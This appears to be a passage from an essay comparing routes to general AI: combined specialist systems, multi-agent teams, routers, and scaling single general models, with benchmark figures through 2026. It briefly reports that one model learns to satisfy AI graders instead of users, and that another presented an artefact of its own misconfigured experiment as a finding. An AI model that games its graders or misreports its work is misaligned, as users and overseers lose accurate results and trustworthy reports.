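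Drexler's main argument is that broad tasks have internal structure. Biomedical research includes running experiments, modelling biological systems, managing projects and deciding which proposals to fund. A single system that did all of this would need the same structure internally, where nobody could see it. Drexler cites a 2017 translation network in which one component sent each sentence fragment to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialise during training. This is good evidence that specialisation is useful, but engineers trained the network as a whole, so it is also an example of one learner developing its own specialists.

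If the gap-filling service can produce a competent system for almost any new task, it is itself a general learner, even if everything it produces is narrow. This is consistent with Drexler's proposal, which allows for broad services, but it means that somebody still has to build the general part. Drexler also found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. That doubt is much less convincing now that frontier models have become so broad.

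Belova and colleagues at Princeton are more specific about the parts. Each would be a small language model, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters, trained to be superhuman in one domain. The training material comes from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this drug blocks this enzyme". A program follows several links in the network to produce a multi-step question along with the correct chain of reasoning. A small, more broadly trained model would act as the orchestrator. Only the specialists needed for a request would run, which would save energy and might allow the system to work on a phone. A hospital could add a model for rare diseases without retraining the others.

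They expect such "societies" to approach the breadth of AGI as the library of specialists grows, leaving little need for one general model. The society is a proposal, although they give examples of individual specialists in medicine. Its orchestrator looks like the weak point. It needs enough specialised knowledge to schedule the pharmacology question after the kidney results, though it does not need everything the specialists know. Encouragingly, Kim and colleagues found that orchestrated teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. However, the weak orchestrators were still general language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

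In the third proposal, general ability arises in a network of agents before any one agent has it, without anyone designing the whole system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Companies deploy many agents with different tools and instructions, and shared communication standards let those agents find each other and exchange work. The paper's example is a financial report that none of the agents could produce alone. One agent takes the request, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends, and the first writes up the results.

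Patchwork AGI might appear gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator if agents can buy each other's services, and people could do the physical tasks. It would have no launch date, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice it in time. They therefore suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains.

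They argue partly from the limits of individual agents, citing evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Frontier models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single system may become general before a network does. Their economic argument has held up better. Businesses choose a cheap, adequate model over an expensive, excellent one for most jobs, so networks of specialised agents may form even if one model could do everything. But a network that forms to save money need not be more capable than the best model in it.

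### General models that call specialist tools

A simpler way to combine systems is to have one general model handle most of a task and call focused programs as tools. Belova and colleagues give the example of a language model that is bad at predicting protein structures and so calls AlphaFold. ChemCrow connects a language model to chemistry programs that help design molecules. In the drug evaluation, a general model could read the trial reports and then call AlphaFold 3 to predict how the drug binds to its target.

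This arrangement avoids several of the failures described above. AlphaFold takes a defined input and returns a defined output, so little can go wrong in the handover, and the general model keeps the rest of the task in one memory. As in the earlier chess engine example, the breadth comes from the general model.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that the general model is indispensable. Chang holds that deliberate reasoning works by selecting and organising patterns a system already has, so it needs a very large stock of them. Language models supply that stock but lack a layer that ties the patterns to the task at hand, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, records earlier commitments and decides when to stop or refuse. If Chang is right, joining focused systems would supply the coordination without the broad knowledge it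 needs to work on. However, the argument relies heavily on an analogy with human cognition, and Chang's experiments test ways of controlling language models, so they do not rule out using something else as the base.

### How much a router could gain

Routing is the easiest kind of combination to measure, because only one system handles each request. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) estimated the most that a router could gain by choosing among six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on fourteen benchmarks, with scores adjusted so that the best model on each benchmark received 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, at 97.6. A router that always picked the best model for each benchmark would score 100, a gain of only 2.4 points.

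Choosing between two models, Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced the whole gain. The possible savings were also small. A router that picked the cheapest model within one point of the best matched the perfect router's score for 5% less.

The average is small, but some of the differences are large. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on whole software projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%, so the choice of model would matter a great deal to a software company. The perfect router also chose a model for each benchmark after seeing the results. A real router has to guess and would do worse, though one that chose a model for each question could in principle do better. Belova and colleagues cite a working router that improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% while using less computation.

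All six models in Kaliaperumal's comparison are general and have overlapping strengths, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a router could gain from specialists with distinct skills. It does show that a specialist is worth adding only if it clearly beats a general model that is already close to the best available on most tests.

### One agent against several

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested when a team of agents is better than one agent. Using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that debated as equals, workers under an orchestrator, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Across six benchmarks, this came to 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, or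 very roughly 3,600 words. A team's discussions therefore used tokens that a single agent could devote to the task.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
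| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, with big gains on some tasks and big losses on others. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks in PlanCraft divide poorly. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Debating teams and orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but a single agent achieved roughly three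 times as many successes per token.

From these results Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb: once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases, adding agents tends to make things worse. The number comes from a fitted formula in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. This threshold is less exact than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could lie well to either side. The evidence for the second term also weakened when the researchers allowed for the fact that results from the same benchmark are not independent. In the table, single agents were below 45% on three benchmarks,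 and teams gained a lot on only one of them.

The 45% rule did poorly in a later test on customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Across thirteen combinations of model and domain, the teams scored 30.5 percentage points lower on average. About three quarters of that gap came from attempts in which the team used up its budget. Where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored lower than the single agent under a budget limit and at best matched it without one. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the work divides into independent parts.

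Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' text output, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

A larger limitation for the focused-first route is that all the agents were general models that differed only in size and in the roles their instructions gave them. The researchers left teams of specially trained models for future work.

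### Adding more agents

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. In their fitted curve, the number of reasoning steps grows faster than the team, which implies that ten agents would take about 157 steps, compared with 7.2 for one. Later work shows that this growth depends on how agents communicate. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), eight agents that could read one another's findings took only about 5.4 times as many steps in total as one agent. In the same study, a debate system that sent the whole group's output to every agent used 5.6 million tokens per question with two agents and 48.5 million with sixteen, while its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

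On SWE-bench Verified, however, the same study's gains still levelled off after eight agents, even with better communication. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, measured by tokens used per agent. This measures efficiency, so it does not show that larger teams built worse applications.

Other studies gave larger teams more total computing power, and performance did keep improving as teams grew. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had to reproduce existing software and were scored on the share of tests their version passed. On the document converter pandoc, one agent reached 33.89% in six hours, 128 agents reached 50.94% and 1,024 agents reached 55.06%. The first 127 extra agents added about 17 points, and the next 896 added only about four. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude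 Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, scores also rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred.

Much of the benefit of using many agents comes from making more attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared agents working separately with agents working in teams. For separate agents, the result is the best score any of them achieves, so adding an agent can never lower it. But the gains shrank quickly, and twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from about a hundred. Adding agents kept helping teams for longer. With a fixed total of a hundred agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either a hundred separate agents or one big team. At equal cost, teams of ten small models also overtook agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking the best attempt requires a reliable way to score attempts. Tests can do this for software,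 but there is no equivalent for deciding whether to prescribe a drug.

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the group that produced the proof had about ten thousand agents working at once, the largest team reported. According to *Avalon-M1*, human researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and carried ideas between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody can say how much the size of the group contributed.

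### Skills that work alone but not together

Adding parts to a system works only if the parts still function when combined. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this for skills inside a single language model. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and, for each skill, trained a separate block of numbers that goes in front of the model's input. One skill shifts the digits of a number to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning the result into 66747328.

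Each skill generally worked well alone. When the researchers put the blocks for two skills in front of the same input and asked for the final answer at once, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on every model they tested. When they ran the model twice, so that the second skill received the written output of the first, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. Training skills alongside particular partners also raised typical accuracy on two models, to 98.0% and 95.3%. But accuracy on those models fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced a partner with another block that did the same job with at least 90% accuracy.

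The tasks were artificial and the models small, so larger models might do better. Still, the result supports using an orchestrator, which keeps systems separate and has them pass on explicit results. It also suggests that developers may not be able to pack many separately trained skills into one model and swap them freely, because a skill's accuracy on its own does not predict whether it will work alongside others.

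### When combining adds ability

How much a combination can add depends largely on how different its parts are. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows this with a simple economic model. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so the model measures competence by the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if either score is low. Each worker alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 on each skill, which gives a competence of 5, while two coders would still have 1.8. By the same formula, one generalist who scores 6 at both skills has a competence of 6, which is higher than the mixed pair's, and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

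Their model treats coordination as a separate ability that determines how large a group can grow before output per worker falls. With a coordination score of 0.75, the best group has six members, and with 0.97 it has about 57. Above 1, a larger group is always better. They chose these numbers for illustration and call it an empirical question whether AI agents will score above 1.

This helps explain why the measured gains are often small. Most teams in these experiments were copies of one general model, which share the same strengths and weaknesses. They gained by covering more material in parallel, making more attempts or using more computing power. Routers and teams of cheap models mainly reduce the cost of work that a better model could already do, or get more from the same spending. That can matter a great deal to a business, but it is weak evidence that combining focused systems leads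 to general ability.

Specialist tools offer a clearer gain because they can give a language model abilities it lacks, as AlphaFold does. A system of strong specialists might offer many such gains at once, and the experiments on copies of general models do not rule that out. But its advantage would shrink whenever a general model caught up in one of its domains, and the orchestrator would still have to handle work not assigned to any specialist.

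For the hospital committee, a combined system would be most useful for predicting how the drug binds and for reading the trials, safety reports and regulations in parallel. One system or person with the whole file should decide whether the benefits justify the risks for these patients, because that decision depends on all the findings together.

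## Building one general learner first

A general model holds what it has learned about kidneys, drugs, statistics and the law in one network, so nobody has to split the hospital committee's question into parts or guess which system to send each one to. Developers train the network first on a large share of everything people have written, then on problems with checkable answers. Hospitals and law firms put it to work only after this training.

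### Predicting the next word

Training starts with a stage called pretraining, which uses a huge collection of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next passage.

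Predicting the next word can teach a network a lot because different passages require different knowledge. For example, a hospital note might read "potassium 6.8 this morning, so we stopped the …". A network can give the right drug a high probability only if its weights somehow capture that 6.8 is dangerously high and that certain drugs raise potassium. The next passage might be a French translation, a recorded chess game or a computer program with its output. The same weights have to handle all of them, so the network gains most from learning what many passages share, such as grammar and arithmetic.

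Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) saw this happen on a small scale in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. A reviewer's opinion of the product helps to predict what they will write next.

However, training pushes a network to learn a skill only as strongly as that skill affects the loss. If a skill matters in one passage in a million, a small network will do better to use its limited capacity on common phrases, which is one reason size matters so much. People also leave much out of what they write. Surgeons describe operations in their reports but rarely write down how hard to pull on a suture.

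### Learning from examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a pretrained network could pick up a task from its prompt. With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 34% of three-digit additions correctly when given only the question, and about 80% when the prompt began with a few solved examples.

Language models can learn a task from a prompt, probably because much ordinary text sets up a pattern and then continues it, as glossaries, tables and exercise sheets do. A network that detects and extends such patterns will predict these texts better, and it can do the same with a pattern that a user makes up. This comes fairly close to the "educable" system Nilsson wanted in 2005, since anyone can teach the model a small job in a paragraph, although the lesson lasts only while it stays in the prompt.

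### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A pretrained network continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam. Developers fix this by training it on sample answers and on people's ratings of competing answers. This training can make up for a large difference in size. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

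Reinforcement learning then improves the model's ability to solve problems. The model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much this adds in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* by rewarding a pretrained model only for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. On a hard American school competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its solutions also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps.

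AlphaGo Zero improved by a similar loop, playing many games and learning from the results. Both methods need an exact way to score each attempt. But a language model starts with broad knowledge, so the same model can practise mathematics, programming and anything else a computer can mark.

For most other work, developers have to use imperfect judges, often another AI model with a list of criteria, so a model may learn what the grader rewards instead of what the user needs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something like this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one writer's reading of users' reports and doesn't establish the cause, but the fault is the kind one would expect from this training.

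### More computation for each answer

A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate steps before answering lets it do more computation on the problem and keep partial results where it can read them again. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to do this at length. Users can now usually choose how much of this reasoning a model does.

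The effect appears in ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on its unfamiliar games. In the organisation's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. The test cost $48,090 at medium effort but only $26,098 at the maximum, presumably because better plans wasted fewer moves. However, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort.

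Developers can also use far more computation on one hard question. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computation per problem at its "Pro" level, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189* (2026).

### Directing the model to a domain

Someone still has to adapt the broad model to a particular job. The hospital could put instructions in the prompt, including its prescribing rules and a few good discharge letters. This takes an afternoon and is easy to undo, but the material has to fit in the prompt, and the model has to process it again every time. The hospital could also connect the model to tools, such as its laboratory database and a program that checks for drug interactions. Or it could fine-tune the model on thousands of its own letters, which changes the weights and so can teach a style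 or skill that is hard to describe. Fine-tuning costs more, and training on one kind of work can make the model worse at others.

Good tools can matter as much as a better model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (2026), Liz Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the group Robocurve, in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let the same model adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, without stopping after each one. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, took four minutes, and cost about $13 per attempt instead of $164.

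### What ten times the computing power buys

Researchers understand the effect of more computing power best for pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text or computing power. By their formula, ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%. They advised using most of any increase in computing power for a larger network and the rest for more text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text, roughly fit this advice.

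The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that the network and the text should grow at about the same rate. They fitted this law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little text. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the network and the training text are, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable.

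Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With ten times the computing power, developers can make both the network and the text about 3.2 times as large, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. The table applies the formula to two real models and to two larger ones that follow this rule. It also gives the perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

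| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's computing power | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's computing power | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |

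Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 0.07, or just under 4%, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.05. But small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same computing power to train, and their losses in the table differ by less than 0.06, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test and Gopher 60.0%. By the formula, balancing network size and amount of text better lowered the loss by nearly as much as ten times the computing power would have.

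The constants are known less precisely than they are written. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) and put the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05. No version of the formula specifies which skills a model will have at a given loss.

Developers have changed how they train models considerably since 2022. A company that expects to run a model billions of times would rather have a small one that is cheap to run, even if it costs more to train. Meta trained the smallest version of its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which the 2022 scaling law does not cover, now account for much of a model's ability. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits investment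 in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

Pretraining loss still matters to developers, though. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved, called on other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace AI development.

### How fast computing power is growing

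In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI*, estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the work needed to reach a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The estimate, from Google DeepMind, multiplies three factors:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
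- Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware each year.
- Algorithms improve, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much computing power each year.

The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They base the third factor partly on how much computing power it takes to match a 2012 image classifier, and they cite a newer estimate of sixfold yearly gains for modern models, which would raise the product to about 22. If spending stopped growing, the original product would drop to 4.5. Genewein and colleagues warn that multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainties.

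On these figures, developers can take a tenfold step like the one in the table about once a year. Existing abilities should also become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if costs fall only fourfold a year, a job needing $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

They leave open whether ability will grow tenfold too. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it would grow exponentially. But if each new gain requires a fixed multiple of computing power, exponential growth in computing would produce only steady progress in ability, which would slow down as soon as spending did.

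### What general models had achieved by late 2026

The clearest results are in research mathematics. OpenAI had 90 solutions in October, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof was first written as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Alpöge guided the approach, but the general model did much of the mathematics.

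Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In software, Genewein and colleagues list the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a search of the Linux operating system that found nearly a thousand security flaws, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

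*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Ethan Mollick, 2026) describes two small tests that show the breadth of a single model. In the first, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were no public instructions for this, but by examining the keyboard's two control apps the model found out how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try. In the second, he asked it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls this model "almost" AGI. His definition leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people.

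### Where their abilities are uneven

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch counts this as failure because a person would have to find and fix the faults in every piece of work.

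The faults were often errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

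Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many standard benchmarks, so models with similar benchmark averages can differ greatly in practical usefulness. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. Epoch is one employer with unusual work, so the scores may not apply to other offices.

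The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, from architecture to animation, and measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Physical skill is the most uneven of all. Laurente-Ticong reports that in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine general models control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main obstacle. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

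On ARC-AGI-3, three companies' models were above 97% by November, and GPT-6 Astra had already needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and real situations often have neither. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in another that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Reducing Astra's effort hardly changed the second score. Much of its difficulty in the standard set-up therefore came from losing track of what it had worked out earlier in the same game.

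The problem is worse between tasks. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so nothing it reads or hears in use changes them, as Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) explains. If a pharmacist corrects the model about how the hospital doses an antibiotic, it will make the same mistake the next day unless the correction is in notes that it rereads. Notes work well for a fact like this, but they seem less suited to what a junior doctor learns over a year on the ward, most of which nobody could write down.

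### Will more of the same close the gaps?

The best evidence that it will is how quickly earlier gaps have closed. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test the kind of learning that models lacked, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models, but that advantage disappeared too.

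Models have also improved at work with less definite goals, though more slowly. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. Fable 5 has since completed 15.8%, although some of that gain came from better software around the models. In six months, the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it never trained on, and on one simulated test it beat most systems built for the purpose.

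These gains can't be credited to more computing power alone. DeepSeek's jump from 15.6% to 71% came from a new stage of training applied to the same pretrained network, and Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% came from a different way of preserving its reasoning. "More of the same" could therefore mean scaling up current methods or continuing to add new ones. The record strongly supports the second approach and provides much less evidence about the first.

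The strongest objection concerns whether a model can keep learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, and an Anthropic employee predicted in November that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too". Sutton does not share their confidence in language models. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises an interview in which Sutton says these models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is only an approximation that it has to keep updating from its own experience. A network with frozen weights cannot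 do this, however long it was trained.

The quarter is a judgement that nobody has measured. The argument behind it is stronger, because it is about a failure that tests at release would miss. A model might pass every exam on its first day in the hospital and be no better a year later, while the junior doctors who started with it had improved.

One reply is that good notes will be enough. The ARC-AGI-3 result offers some support, since Astra learned the rules of each game without any change to its weights, but those games are short compared with a career. Another reply is to let the weights change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training notes and update its weights from them. A one-billion-parameter model that had solved none of the test puzzles went on to solve over 70%. But as the updates accumulated, the model gradually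 lost earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with an algorithm his group has developed. If so, the algorithm would be another new ingredient, but it would still belong to the general-first route, because Sutton and Javed also want to build a single general learner.

The gaps in judgement are harder to assess. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games, where the largest advances have come. Epoch's open-ended tasks can't be checked this way. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on them than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier, but Fable 5.2 scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1, so any ceiling is higher than it seemed in October.

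Epoch's and ARC Prize's tests would not settle whether a model's learning lasts, because each new task or game starts afresh. A better test would keep one model in the same job for six months, give it the notes and corrections a new employee would get, and compare its work at the end with its work in the first week.

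## Theoretical arguments over specialisation and generality

A six-month trial in one hospital would show how well one model performs one job. Some researchers have sought more general results, trying to prove that no single system can do everything well, or that a set of specialists must outperform one broad model. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions about how tasks relate to one another.

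### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose a hospital records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient and wants a program to predict who will be back within a month. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of facts. Suppose also, for simplicity, that patients with the same facts always have the same outcome. The program is trained on the outcomes for 1,000 combinations and has to predict the other 24. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sets of outcomes for those 24, and patients with any given combination come back in exactly half of them. If all 16.8 million are equally likely, every method of prediction gets 12 of the 24 right on average, whether it is a neural network, a coin toss or a program that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

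This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. All learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem equally likely. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a matching theorem for search methods, which look for the best option among many. People often cite these theorems as proof that each problem needs its own specialised method.

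In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that this equal weighting is a tool for proofs, not a description of the real world. The theorems do imply that a method does well to the extent that it suits the problems it is used on. If it beats random guessing on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the others, but these losses don't matter if the other problems never come up.

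Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that rearranging a problem's outcomes among its inputs always produces a problem in the set. In the hospital example, a world where frail patients tend to come back would have to be no more likely than one where the same outcomes were spread among patients at random. Igel and Toussaint also show that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition. For problems whose inputs vary continuously, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result holds only in a few extreme cases.

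The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several learning methods on held-back data and uses the one that does best. This procedure, called cross-validation, is itself a learning method, so averaged over all possible problems it does no better than choosing the method that tested worst. A router choosing among specialists is the same kind of procedure. If the theorem ruled out general systems, it would also rule out a router with its library of specialists.

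### Why real tasks are different

Wolpert also warns the other side that the fact that real problems are not all equally likely does not show which method to use. Choosing a method requires evidence about which problems are common.

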